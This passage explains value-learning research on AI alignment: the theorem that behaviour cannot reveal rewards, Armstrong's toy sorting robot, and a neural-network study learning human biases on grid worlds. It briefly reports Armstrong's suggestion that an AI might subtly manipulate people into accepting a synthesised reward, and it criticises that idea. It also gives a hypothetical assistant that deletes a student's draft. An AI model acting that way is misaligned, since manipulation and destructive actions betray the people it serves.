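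Armstrong and Mindermann prove the general version for any programming language in which these conversions add at most c bits. In such a language, the three degenerate pairs are within c bits of the minimum length, and negating both the planner and the reward changes a pair's length by at most c bits.

Degenerate pairs within c bits of the minimum could still be far less probable than the sensible pair, provided the sensible pair is the shortest of all. If each bit halves the probability, a difference of 20 bits makes one explanation about a million times as likely as another. Simplicity is less likely to help determine the reward's sign. Code that finds the highest number is about as long as code that finds the lowest, so there is little reason to expect the true reward to be much simpler than its opposite.

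#### Limits on running time and other repairs

The greedy pair is short but slow. To choose among 100 actions, it runs the whole policy 100 times, once to score each action. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that penalising slow programs, by adding the running time or its logarithm to the program's length, does nothing against the indifferent planner, which runs the policy once and ignores the reward. The other two degenerate pairs also survive this penalty if the planner is allowed to read the reward function's source code, because it can then detect that the code is only a wrapper around the policy and run the policy directly. Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch the proof of this.

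Limiting only the complexity of the reward does not help either, because a reward of zero is as simple as possible. Limiting only the planner's complexity also fails, because the greedy planner just searches for the highest reward. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex does not solve the problem, since an observer can meet that requirement by using the indifferent planner in some states and the greedy one in others. In the example, the person would eat donuts at lunch out of fixed habit and salad at dinner because it is rewarded.

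Machine learning engineers penalise complicated models using regularisation, rather than by calculating Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can do in general. In a note introducing Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Rohin Shah says the proof does not clearly apply to regularisation, but suggests that regularisation would fail too.

### The conjecture about the sensible pair

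Occam's razor gives the wrong answer only if the sensible decomposition is noticeably longer than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, but they do not prove it, and they describe their arguments as mostly qualitative.

They point out that human biases need long descriptions. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods. A full account of a person's planner would have to specify how strong this anchoring effect is, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. But the description of the policy is also long, because it already includes the effect of every bias on every action. If a brain contains something like a set of wants and a faulty way of pursuing them, the shortest program for the person's behaviour might describe those two things. In that case the sensible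 pair would be the simplest, and the conjecture would be false.

Armstrong and Mindermann also note that philosophers and economists have long failed to find a simple method for inferring what people want from how they behave. This is weak evidence that no simple method exists, as Armstrong and Mindermann partly acknowledge, because a method with a short description can be very hard to find.

Their better argument is that a sensible split into reward and bias includes judgements that the policy does not contain. American and Indian participants in one study explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about which choices in a gambling puzzle were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Two observers with the same complete record of a person's behaviour could therefore disagree about which actions were mistakes.

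Armstrong (2021) illustrates this in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* with an auction in which someone bids more for milk chocolate than for dark. The auctioneer calls the milk chocolate "sweet" and the dark "sour", and before each sale reads out a random number, which pulls the bids towards it. The bidder may prefer milk chocolate, or may prefer dark but bid more for milk because the pleasant word "sweet" biases them or makes the chocolate more enjoyable. Likewise, the random number may bias the bidder, or the bidder may enjoy naming prices close to numbers they have just heard. Combining the three explanations for the higher bids on milk chocolate with the two for the number's effect gives six pairs, all of which fit the same bids.

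Armstrong argues that even further experiments can't distinguish a reward from a bias without assumptions about the bidder. Suppose bidders could choose the number instead of being given a random one. Someone who enjoyed matching it might pick a low number and pay less, while someone who knew they were biased might pick their own valuation to cancel the effect. This reading assumes that people want more money and are fairly good at getting it. Without that assumption, an observer can explain any result by adding another reward, such as one for picking numbers close to one's own valuation.

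How far this supports the conjecture depends on how many bits such choices take in total. Picking one of six pairs takes less than three bits, which is negligible. If a person had 300 biases, and each needed a separate yes-or-no judgement about whether it was really a preference, the sensible pair would need 300 extra bits and Occam's razor would never select it. But if a short rule settled all 300 at once, the extra length would be small. Nobody has found such a rule or proved that none exists.

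### Objections to the argument

Complexity depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that one could design a language in which the sensible pair is written as the single character 0 and every other pair is extremely long. They therefore restrict the result to languages in which the basic conversions are short, as they are in ordinary languages. This seems fair, since a language that made the sensible pair short would already have to contain the answer. But they concede that what makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open question.

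The draft submitted to NeurIPS formally assumed that a person's biases would take more than 5C bits to describe even for someone who already had the policy, where C is a constant that depends on the language. One of the three reviewers called this assumption strong and unjustified, said that the 5 looked contrived to make the proof work, and wanted the size of the constant pinned down. The authors' reply persuaded the reviewer that the biases probably are complex given the policy, and the reviewer raised the paper's score. The later version replaces the assumption with the informal conjecture.

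The same reviewer saw little new in the no-free-lunch theorem, because Everitt and colleagues had already proved that regret is high if nothing is known about how the signal was distorted. The reviewer thought that replacing the distortion with a planner took little work, and that the original contribution was to show that simplicity does not help. Everitt and colleagues do deserve the credit for the regret bound, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite them for it.

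Another reviewer complained that the paper made strong claims about people without testing them in an experiment with human subjects. The theorems do not need such an experiment, and no experiment on behaviour alone could decide between decompositions that predict the same behaviour. The reviewer also objected that existing methods perform well without recovering the true reward. This is a good point about tasks in which a machine only has to do as well as the person it learns from.

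Christiano's essay explains where this defence fails. A perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a machine imitate that person. To do better, the machine needs to know which parts of the behaviour were mistakes, so Christiano calls the error model "the main affair". The usual standard in machine learning, that more accurate models are better, doesn't help identify those mistakes. Christiano also doubts that a principled theory of what the brain optimises would help, because the most likely answer is something like reproductive success.

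He does think the approach works in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational and a simple error model is roughly right. Designing a city or running a company is probably not narrow enough.

### Love or money

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a poker hand based on an example by Xavier O'Rourke. Alice (not the procrastinator) holds two kings, and the five shared cards are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king, so she has a full house. Only one of the 990 hands Bob could hold, the other two tens, beats hers, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice can call, which leads to a showdown, or fold and let Bob win.

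She may want the money, or she may want Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win a big pot. In this hand the two rewards are exact opposites, and what she does depends on how she judges his cards.

| | Alice goes by the cards and expects to win | Alice goes by Bob's confidence and expects to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Alice wants money | Call | Fold |
| Alice wants Bob | Fold | Call |

Alice calls. She could be after money and trusting the odds, or after Bob and trusting his confidence.

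*Poker example not deducing someone's preferences*, Armstrong's original account, notes that people have strong reasons to lie about both attraction and poker strategy, so asking her might not reveal what she wants. Watching her for longer might not either. She may have played hard for money earlier in the evening because she thought Bob would enjoy beating a worthy opponent, and even if she goes home with him, he may be a consolation prize.

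Alice's algorithm would be more informative. In one version, she calculates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Anyone who read the code would say that the first Alice wants money and the second wants Bob.

This conclusion relies on the labels in the code. *Figuring out what Alice wants part II* raises the possibility that Alice thinks Bob is a good bluffer. Bob's confidence would then mean he had weak cards, and the second algorithm would be calling to win. Armstrong suggests checking how the estimate changes when Bob shows his hand. If it moves in the right direction each time, it probably is an estimate of how good his cards are. A human brain has no labels, so researchers would have to work out what each part of it represents.

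Some algorithms contain no goal. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong describes a machine that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then presses another. The switch could be brainwashing the machine, freeing it to do what it always wanted, or changing what it enjoys. The whole program is only a few lines long, and it fits all three descriptions. Armstrong's later work looks for preferences in an agent's internal models, which at least gives an observer more evidence than behaviour alone.

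### How people read one another

People work out what others want every day and often agree about it, which needs explaining if the theorem applies to any observer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people agree because they share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observing behaviour. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong gives the examples of recognising that someone is angry and knowing that being drunk impairs judgement. He agrees that we could normally tell whether Alice wants love or money by seeing how she responds when Bob flirts, or what she does after glimpsing his cards. But another possible agent wants Bob and still behaves in every situation exactly like an Alice who wants money. We dismiss that agent because we assume that people are not like that.

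Armstrong concludes that inferring values is "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". Researchers would only need to extract the assumptions that people already use, rather than derive the right ones from first principles.

A commenter objects that this is no easier than the original problem. The rules by which people infer one another's wants are also hidden, and behaviour identifies them no better than it identifies the wants. Armstrong accepts that extracting the rules is no easier, but does not think it is insoluble. He mentions the advantage that the same rules would apply to everyone, whereas learning one person's values would reveal nobody else's. Yet an AI that copied people's shared judgements would also copy any errors in them.

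Another commenter disputes how many assumptions are needed. They report picking up a knife that morning and making a sandwich. An anti-rational decomposition would imply that they had wanted to stab themselves, so they argue that one such example should be enough to discard it. With a few more constraints of this kind and a large set of examples, they expect machine learning to find a good enough reward.

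Armstrong replies that the knife rules out the absurd cases but leaves a great many wrong rewards, many of them simpler than the right one. He argues that by the time researchers had added enough constraints to exclude them all, they would in effect have written the reward by hand. The theorem does not settle this disagreement, because it shows only that some assumption is necessary. Whether a few assumptions are enough is partly an empirical question, which researchers have begun to study by training neural networks to learn the bias and the reward together.

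## A sorting robot with conflicting preferences

Because behaviour alone cannot reveal a reward, Armstrong began to look for preferences inside an agent's internal models. His June 2019 research agenda proposes to collect a person's many inconsistent preferences and combine them into a single reward, which he calls a utility function. He gave this approach at least a 10 per cent chance of leading to a safe AI.

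In *Full toy model for preference learning* (2019), Armstrong applies most of the agenda to a robot that sorts blue eggs ("bleggs") and red cubes ("rubes"). A conveyor belt brings the objects into the room, moves them one square to the right at each of 1,000 timesteps, and eventually carries them out. The robot can carry one object at a time and drop it on the floor or in one of four bins. Armstrong imagines that sloppy training has left the robot with many small models of what is good, which suit different situations and don't quite agree.

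### Reading preferences from internal models

A partial preference is a judgement, within a mental model, that one situation is better than another if everything else is the same. *Toy model piece #4* (2019) gives the example of preferring a chocolate ice cream to a kick in the groin. Each partial preference has a weight, which is its strength relative to the agent's other preferences.

This method uses information about the process that produces the choices, so it can assign different preferences to two people who behave identically. Armstrong acknowledges that counting these inner judgements as what the person wants is still a normative assumption. The method also depends on symbol grounding, which means working out which patterns in a brain stand for "I" or "rich". The toy model assumes someone has already done this.

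People have very few of their preferences in mind at any moment. *One-step hypothetical preferences* proposes to bring out the rest with short prompts, such as a friend's question or an email, that make a person imagine a situation and judge it, even if they don't answer. The prompt has to be brief and the first in a given period, perhaps a week, so that it reveals the person's values without changing them. It can raise a problem the person has never considered, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights.

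Some questions involve several preferences at once. *Simple and composite partial preferences* (2019) gives the example of the Notre-Dame fire, where ten firefighters could go in to save a relic, but with a 10 per cent chance that all of them will die. Few people already have a preference about that, so they have to reason it out. Similarly, the robot compares a rube in the rube bin with a rube on the belt by comparing the bin with the floor, then the floor with the belt.

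Armstrong (2019), in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, imagines repeatedly asking someone what they would pay for a small violin. The answers average about 5.5, but they differ between morning, midday and evening, and change if the description includes the word "handmade". One could take the average, give extra weight to the evening because it has fewer answers, or decide that the person is most themselves at a particular time of day.

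A real questioner would get only one or two answers before the questions changed how the person felt about the violin. Armstrong suggests learning from other purchases how the time of day and the wording affect this person's prices, and then correcting a single answer. A commenter asks why the later answers should be considered the distorted ones, since people's opinions usually improve when they think for longer. As with choosing a donut for now and a salad for next week, we can't tell from the answers alone which should count.

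### Weights that do not add up

The robot has five kinds of preference about where the objects should go. It cares less about bleggs, so Armstrong subtracts 3 from the first four weights.

| Preference | Weight for rubes | Weight for bleggs |
|---|---|---|
| Right bin over wrong bin | 20 | 17 |
| Right bin over floor | 12 | 9 |
| Floor over wrong bin | 12 | 9 |
| Floor over belt | 2 | 0 |
| Any square on the belt over the next one to the right | 1 | 1 |

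The first three rows are inconsistent. For a rube, the right bin is better by 20 in a direct comparison of the two bins, but by 12 + 12 = 24 when the two comparisons with the floor are added together. No values for the two bins and the floor can match all three weights.

At first Armstrong combined such preferences by adding them up, and *Toy model piece #5* (2019) explains why he stopped. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and C, and prefers B to C, D and E, all with a weight of 1. Each comparison gives half a point to the winner and takes half a point from the loser. A wins twice, while B wins three times and loses once, so both end with 1 even though the agent prefers A to B. If the agent also preferred B to some sixth outcome, B would score higher than A, simply because it had appeared in more comparisons.

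The replacement is a rule that Armstrong calls energy minimisation. Each preference works like a spring between two outcomes. The spring is at rest when the gap between their values equals the preference's weight, and it stores energy when the gap is larger or smaller. The combined reward is the set of values with the least total energy:

energy = Σ w × (w − gap)², summed over all the preferences

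If a preference ranks more than two outcomes, as "the more people smile, the better" does, its energy is an average over the pairs it ranks. In the example with five outcomes, if B is fixed at 0, then A is at 2/3, C is at −2/3, and D and E are at −1. The gap between A and C is 4/3, a compromise between the gap of 1 that the agent gives directly and the gap of 2 implied by adding its A–B and B–C gaps.

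For the robot, let the floor be worth 0. Because the second and third weights are equal, the right bin is worth some amount x and the wrong bin −x, so the gap between the bins is 2x:

energy = w1(w1 − 2x)² + w2(w2 − x)² + w3(w3 − x)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

x = (2w1² + w2² + w3²) / (4w1 + w2 + w3)

For rubes this comes to (800 + 144 + 144) / (80 + 12 + 12) = 1088/104 = 10.46. For bleggs it comes to (578 + 81 + 81) / (68 + 9 + 9) = 740/86 = 8.60. The rube's value lies between the 10 implied by the direct comparison of the bins and the 12 implied by each comparison with the floor.

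Each weight appears twice in the energy, once as the gap the robot reports and once as how much that report matters. *Toy model piece #5* justifies this by saying that the two are usually correlated in people, though they might not be in other agents. Counting all three reports equally would change the values only slightly, to 10.67 and 8.67.

The rule also gives an answer when preferences run in a circle. An earlier toy agent, which came out of discussions at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has three rankings of the possible outcomes. It takes an action if at least two of the rankings put it first, and otherwise chooses at random. Suppose its first ranking is donut, salad, noodles, its second is salad, noodles, donut, and its third is noodles, donut, salad. It picks the donut over the salad, the salad over the noodles and the noodles over the donut, each by two rankings to one.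 The energy rule, with equal weights, would make all three meals worth the same, because the gaps in value around a circle must add up to zero.

That agent was meant as a test for algorithms that learn from choices. One reasonable requirement is that if one outcome is above another in all three rankings, a machine serving the agent should never bring about the worse one when it could bring about the better one. According to the post that proposed the agent, a human brain is more complicated than this.

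### Places that the robot never compares

The last two rows of the weights produce strange values. For a rube, the robot dislikes the belt in general and each step to the right, and the rule combines these dislikes into a penalty of 4.44 when the rube leaves the room.

For a blegg, the preference for the floor over the belt would have a weight of 2 − 3 = −1. Armstrong does not allow negative weights, so the preference disappears. The robot can still rank the squares of the belt against each other, but no preference compares them with the floor or the bins. Raising or lowering the value of every belt square by the same amount therefore leaves the energy unchanged.

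When two sets of outcomes have no comparison between them, Armstrong by default gives both the same average value, here 0. The four squares of the belt are then worth 2, 1, 0 and −1, and leaving the room is worth −2. Common-sense values would be 0, −1, −2 and −3, with −4 for leaving. Under Armstrong's values, a blegg at the left end of the belt is worth more than one on the floor. This rarely affects what the robot does, because it can lift objects off the belt at any time before the episode ends. But a robot holding a blegg at the end of the episode, with no bin in reach, would score better by putting it back on the belt.

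A reader of *Toy model piece #5* asked why unconnected sets should have equal averages. Armstrong replied that there is no information to tell them apart, and that the choice behaves well when a further preference distinguishes between them. Someone had raised a more serious problem with an earlier version. Suppose a person says that more social contact is better if everyone has food and shelter, and that if they had to live in extreme poverty, they would prefer a country with a good safety net. The person hasn't compared the worlds of plenty with the worlds of poverty, so the equal-average default would rate the two groups equally good on average.

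Asking another question would settle that case, since almost anyone would say that plenty is better. The default is more worrying when it applies to outcomes that nobody thinks to ask about.

### Preferences about preferences

Armstrong gives the robot two meta-preferences, his term for opinions it has about its own preferences. One, with a weight of 1, is that rubes and bleggs should be treated symmetrically. The other, with a weight of 2, is that only preferences involving the bins should matter.

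A meta-preference changes the weights of other preferences by at most its own weight. The symmetry preference lowers each rube weight by 1 and raises each blegg weight by 1. The first three weights become 19, 11 and 11 for rubes and 18, 10 and 10 for bleggs, and the same formula now gives 9.84 for rubes and 9.22 for bleggs. A symmetry preference with a weight of 1.5 would have made these rube and blegg weights equal.

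The second meta-preference has a weight of 2, which is enough to remove the belt values altogether. Although those values range from +2 to −4.44, they come from two preferences with weights of 2 and 1, and taking 2 off each weight leaves nothing.

Unlike the walker in Evans and colleagues' model, whose planner could go wrong, this robot has no planner. Its odd feelings about the belt count as a mistake, rather than part of what it wants, because the robot itself rejects them. That standard is reasonable, but it depends heavily on general principles that an agent may hold without having thought through which preferences they would delete.

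The robot gives slightly different weights when the same question is worded differently, and the calculation so far has used only the averages. Armstrong also gives the robot a meta-preference about how the weights are combined, which is to reduce each one by the standard deviation of the answers. With this reduction, the values are 9 for rubes and 8.40 for bleggs, which is what the formula gives if the three standard deviations are 1, 2 and 2. The final reward mixes these with the earlier values of 9.84 and 9.22. The proportions depend on the weight of this meta-preference relative to a default weight for the standard method. The designer has to choose the default weight, because nothing about the robot determines it.

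Armstrong then puts a second robot in the room. The first robot says in advance that it doesn't care which of them does the sorting, but when asked halfway through, it wants to have contributed at least as much as the other. If its own contribution is U and the other's is U′, its reward is roughly the smaller of 2U and U + U′. If it has contributed 3 and the other robot 5, its reward is 6, so one more unit of its own work adds 2 and one more from the other robot adds nothing. Once it has caught up, it cares equally about both robots' contributions.

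The robot's forecast conflicts with its later answer, and again a default has to settle the conflict unless the robot has a view about which should count. The robot might believe that its future opinions should count, but wrongly expect them to be impartial. Armstrong's procedure then uses the competitive reward, because the procedure follows the robot's principle that its future opinions count and corrects its mistaken forecast of what they will be.

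### Purple cubes and a button

The robot's preferences don't cover objects that are neither rubes nor bleggs, such as purple cubes and purple eggs. Armstrong considers three ways to extend the reward to them. The robot could ignore purple objects, but this requires a sharp line between a slightly purple rube and a slightly reddish purple cube. It could treat a purple cube as partly a rube, so that an object that is half rube earns half the usual reward. Or it could use the two spare bins, putting rubes in the first bin, purple cubes in the second, purple eggs in the third and bleggs in the fourth.

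A purple icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces, is harder to classify. Its colour is halfway between red and blue, and it is fairly round but has flat faces. If this robot relies on colour first and sharp edges second, it will judge the icosahedron to be closer to a rube. A robot that learned the same categories through other features could call it a blegg.

Finally, objects arrive that resemble neither category. Some change shape, some are alive and some float in the air. The robot can press a button that stops them coming. If only the bins matter to it, the button is useless, because the robot loses nothing by ignoring strange objects. If it still has its belt values, it might count an unknown object leaving the room as a loss.

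Suppose that an object could turn out to be half rube and half blegg. The robot would then lose 4.44/2 + 2/2 = 3.22 by leaving it on the belt, and 4.30 or 5.23 on the original values by putting it in the wrong bin. A robot that worries more about losses than gains would give up as much as 3.22 to avoid the object. With the common-sense belt values for bleggs, where leaving one loses 4 instead of 2, it would give up as much as 4.22. The robot's caution therefore depends on the arbitrary default for places that it never compares. The meta-preference that removes the belt values also removes the robot's only reason to press the button.

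### Criticism of the model and the agenda

Armstrong made up the robot's preferences and their weights instead of having it learn them from data. He writes that he would have preferred to use an existing machine learning agent with overlapping, contradictory models, but could not find one transparent enough. He also gave the robot tiny, arbitrary preferences, with a weight of 0.001, for one floor tile over another, and declared that a learning algorithm would recognise them as noise. He says this is the part of the example that most needs a real agent.

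The model shows that the calculation can be carried out. It is poor evidence that the results are good, because the robot's main preferences differ in strength but not in direction, so almost any way of combining them would have the robot put each object in its own bin. The method matters mainly for the belt, the second robot and the purple objects, where a default usually determines the answer.

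There is also no hidden reward to compare the results with. One commenter on the agenda argued that people have no "actual preferences" beyond the ones that a model of them assigns, so an AI could never check its answer against them. Armstrong agreed, and said this was one reason he wrote of synthesising a reward rather than learning one. He aims for an adequate result that avoids disaster. He thinks the process offers some protection, because the preferences it combines would include a strong one against killing everyone.

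One commenter on *Full toy model for preference learning* called it a nice illustration of a very abstract algorithm. Another thought that models of people need "precisely one more level of indirection than this". A model that consists of people's survey answers will copy the mistakes they make in answering. For example, people have trouble using a consistent scale for things that differ in importance by a factor of a thousand, and often don't know it. The toy model subtracts a penalty for answers that vary, but that penalty would not apply to an answer that is wrong in the same way every time.

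*Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* objects to the agenda's whole style. Image recognition researchers spent years designing features by hand, but what worked in the end was bigger models and more computing power. The critic sees the agenda as another list of hand-designed parts, and compares it to drawing a dam before learning how water and concrete behave. The critic also suspects that much of the difficulty is hidden in the first step, which is to find a person's preferences together with the mental models in which the person holds them. The toy model supports this suspicion, since it begins after that step.

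The critic is most wary of preferences about preferences, or meta-preferences, because people often endorse principles that would be disastrous in practice. Under Armstrong's agenda, a weakly held principle need not overrule a strong attachment, such as love for a particular person. Likewise, the robot's meta-preference with a weight of 2 could never erase a preference with a weight of 20. But it can erase any number of weak preferences at once, and a person's weak preferences might matter a great deal in total.

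Some readers doubt that people have preferences in the required sense. In the comments on the critique, one reader calls Armstrong's concept "too leaky an abstraction". This reader thinks that people have good or bad feelings about mental actions, and that a preference is only a pattern an observer sees in the results. A commenter on *One-step hypothetical preferences* raises a similar objection, that someone may prefer an apple to an orange today and the reverse tomorrow. Armstrong replies that this preference depends on circumstances. The commenter accepts that such conditions help, but worries that if people overlook them so easily, an AI built on the theory may overlook others.

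Armstrong conceded more on how to extend a preference to new situations. According to the agenda, standard machine learning should already be able to do this. One reader valued the existence of happy conscious experiences but had no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one, and did not see how machine learning could work it out. Armstrong agreed that machine learning was "not up to the task yet, at all", and said the problem belonged with symbol grounding.

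People may also refuse the result. Armstrong expects that if a machine told someone what they really prefer, they would almost inevitably say no, partly because a machine had said it. He suggests involving the person in the process and perhaps, if the reward seems quite safe, having the AI subtly manipulate them towards accepting it. A commenter replied that anyone who discovered the manipulation would trust the AI less and rebel more. That seems right, and manipulation would also undermine the agenda's own rule that questions should not change the values they are meant to reveal.

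### What Armstrong did next

By 2022 Armstrong was at the company Aligned AI, working on the problem that the purple cubes had raised. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer he co-wrote, defines concept extrapolation as safely extending a concept or goal from a narrow training context to a more general one. It argues that an aligned AI would need this ability.

This work did use learning algorithms. In the AXRP podcast interview *18 - Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong describes a set of pictures in which every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every other face has "sad". The pictures fit a goal about faces and a goal about words equally well. When an AI trained on them is given a picture where the face and the word conflict, it should produce both goals as candidates. Armstrong says that his team could do this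 with fairly standard training methods. He thinks getting the right goal onto the list of candidates is harder than choosing from it, and he regards asking a human to choose as a stopgap.

Energy minimisation comes up again in the interview, where Armstrong suggests scoring each candidate on several criteria, such as simplicity and agreement with people's meta-preferences, and choosing the one with the lowest energy. The host, Daniel Filan, asks what would exclude a candidate that matches everything a person has wanted so far but reverses it tomorrow. Averaging it with the sensible candidate would give zero, as if the person wanted nothing. Armstrong answers that people's values rarely flip for no reason, and that people would say, if asked, that they don't want them to. He adds that using such statements as evidence already assumes a connection between what people say and what they value.

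## Learning an unknown bias with a neural network

Evans and colleagues built temptation into their model of the walker. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues instead used a neural network to try to learn the bias from behaviour, without giving it a list of biases to choose from. They tested the method on simulated agents whose true rewards they knew.

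One example is a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student has underestimated the work, a mistake psychologists call the planning fallacy. An observer who allows only for hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. An assistant that acted on this conclusion could delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

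### The grid and the demonstrators

The task takes place on randomly generated grids of 14 by 14 squares, some of which are walls. Seven squares carry a reward, which can be positive or negative. An agent can move in four directions or stay where it is, and each move has some chance of sending it sideways. The agent can stay on a good square and keep collecting the reward, so doing well mostly means finding the best square.

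The researchers call the agents that supply the behaviour demonstrators. One of them plans optimally, and five have a bias:

- The naive and sophisticated discounters respond to temptation as Evans and colleagues' walkers do, except that the sophisticated one's detour is dangerous as well as long.
- The overconfident agent overestimates the chance that its moves will succeed, so it takes short cuts beside squares with large negative rewards.
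- The underconfident agent underestimates that chance and makes wide detours.
- The myopic agent plans only a few steps ahead, so it goes to a nearby reward and may never discover the best one.

Each of the six also has a noisy version that chooses its actions by the Boltzmann rule, which makes twelve demonstrators in all.

### Assumptions that replace the impossible problem

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies here too, so Shah and colleagues have to assume something about the planner. They first assume that a demonstrator plans the same way on all sufficiently similar tasks, so they use one network for all the grids. In an interview with Filan (2020), Shah concedes that planning "the same way" has no exact meaning, because a single planner could contain a separate instruction for every map. The assumption helps only if simpler planners are more likely, so the researchers rely on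 the tendency of neural networks to learn simple rules and on a small penalty on large weights.

This counts heavily against the indifferent planner, which ignores the reward. To reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour, it would have to memorise a policy for each of thousands of maps. The original greedy pair is impossible because it rewards particular actions, and the researchers allow rewards only for squares. But a similar pair is still possible. Its planner looks one step ahead, and its reward for each square is the total value of being there under the true reward. This pair reproduces an optimal demonstrator on every map, but it would do little harm in this experiment because the square with the highest value is also the one with the highest reward.

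The negated pair is more dangerous, and it also survives, because it is about as simple as the true pair and fits every map equally well. Shah and colleagues consider two further assumptions, either of which would exclude it:

- Near-optimality means that the demonstrator's planner is close to the best one. This excludes the negated and anti-greedy planners, which seek out low rewards.
- Known rewards means that the observer knows what the demonstrator wants on some of the maps. If the demonstrator keeps walking to squares that the observer knows to be good, it can't be trying to minimise its reward. The known rewards also count against the one-step planner, which would fail to reach distant rewards on those maps.

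### A planner that can run backwards

The network has to work as a planner and also let the researchers infer a reward from a policy. They use a value iteration network, which imitates the standard method of solving the Bellman equation. That method starts with a rough value for every square, then repeatedly recalculates each value from the neighbouring squares until the values settle.

The network does the same with components from image recognition. A small filter slides over the map and, for each action, adds up the rewards and values around each square. The next layer keeps the highest total. The researchers' network repeats this 10 times. The numbers in the filter represent the chances of ending up in each neighbouring square, and the network learns them from data.

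Every step is differentiable, so a computer can calculate how a small change to any filter or reward would affect the predicted actions. Gradient descent uses these calculations to reduce the mismatch between the predicted and observed actions in small steps. It can be used to train the planner by adjusting only the filters, or to infer what the demonstrator wants by adjusting only the rewards.

Algorithm 1 uses known rewards:

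1. Train the planner on 7,000 maps with known rewards until it reproduces the demonstrator's policies as well as it can.
2. Freeze the planner. On each of 1,000 other maps, adjust a guessed reward until the planner's output matches the observed policy.

Algorithm 2 assumes near-optimality and has no known rewards:

1. Simulate an optimal agent on 7,000 maps with invented rewards, and train the planner to imitate it.
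2. Freeze the planner and infer rewards for the demonstrator's 8,000 maps, as if the demonstrator were optimal.
3. Adjust the planner and the rewards together to improve the fit.

A planner with a single adjustable number, the bias b, shows how the two differ. It adds b to the reward of whichever food is nearer, then applies the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. On a task with known rewards, a nearby donut is worth 1 and a distant salad 2, and the person takes the donut 73 times in 100. Since ln(73/27) is about 1, 1 + b − 2 = 1, so b = 2. On a new task with unknown rewards, the person takes each food half the time. If the two foods were worth the same, this planner would predict the donut 88 times in 100. Algorithm 1 therefore raises the salad's reward until it is 2 more than the donut's, which gives the observed even split.

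Algorithm 2 would start with b = 0 and have data only from the new task. Equal rewards fit the even split perfectly, so the algorithm would stop without finding a bias. More tasks like this one wouldn't help, because each would have its own unknown rewards. Algorithm 2 can detect a bias only from behaviour that no reward would produce in an optimal agent, such as setting off towards one square and turning aside for another.

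The near-optimality assumption only sets the starting point of training, so its strength also depends on how long the training lasts and how large its steps are. Filan asks why the researchers did not penalise departures from the optimal planner throughout training. Shah answers that starting from the optimal planner was the first approach that came to mind and seemed to work, but agrees that a penalty would be easier to control.

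### How much reward each method recovered

The researchers score each method by planning perfectly with the inferred reward and measuring how much of the true reward this earns, as a percentage of the maximum. As baselines, they train the same network to imitate either an optimal or a Boltzmann agent, then infer rewards without changing the network further. These baselines therefore have the same approximation errors as the learning algorithms. The last column shows results with the network replaced by an exact planner that does not account for the five biases. All figures are averages over 10 runs.

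| Demonstrator | Assumed optimal | Assumed Boltzmann | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 | Exact planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Sophisticated | 87.5 | 77.1 | 91.8 | 87.9 | 96.7 |
| Myopic | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
| Underconfident | 88.0 | 74.7 | 86.7 | 88.5 | 98.9 |
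| Noisy optimal | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Noisy naive | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Noisy sophisticated | 51.5 | 74.5 | 98.8 | 77.0 | 48.0 |
| Noisy myopic | 77.7 | 90.8 | 95.6 | 91.9 | 83.4 |
| Noisy overconfident | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |
| Noisy underconfident | 86.7 | 91.3 | 91.2 | 92.4 | 92.1 |
| Average | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

On average, both learning algorithms beat both fixed assumptions. Much of this advantage comes from coping with noise rather than from learning a systematic bias. Assuming optimality works better than assuming Boltzmann noise for all six noiseless demonstrators, and worse for all six noisy ones. An observer who knew only whether the demonstrator was noisy, and chose the assumption accordingly, would average 85.7, almost as good as Algorithm 2.

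Algorithm 1 does better than this observer because of two demonstrators, the noisy naive and noisy sophisticated discounters. It recovers more than 98 per cent of the reward for both, at least 21 percentage points more than under either assumption. On the other ten demonstrators, it averages 87.7 per cent and the observer 87.6 per cent. Algorithm 2 does about as well as the Boltzmann assumption on the two noisy discounters, so there is little sign that it learned their bias.

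Shah told Filan that known rewards had helped less than expected. Most of the demonstrators were close to optimal, and Shah and colleagues suggest that Algorithm 1 was at a disadvantage because it did not start from an optimal planner. An algorithm could both use known rewards and start from an optimal planner, but the paper does not report one.

The scoring also penalizes some errors only lightly. A biased agent that reaches the best square by a poor route still reveals where that square is, and anyone who knows its location can earn most of the available reward. The myopic agent may never reach that square, which probably explains why four of the five methods do worse on it than on any other noiseless demonstrator.

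### What the approximate planner cost

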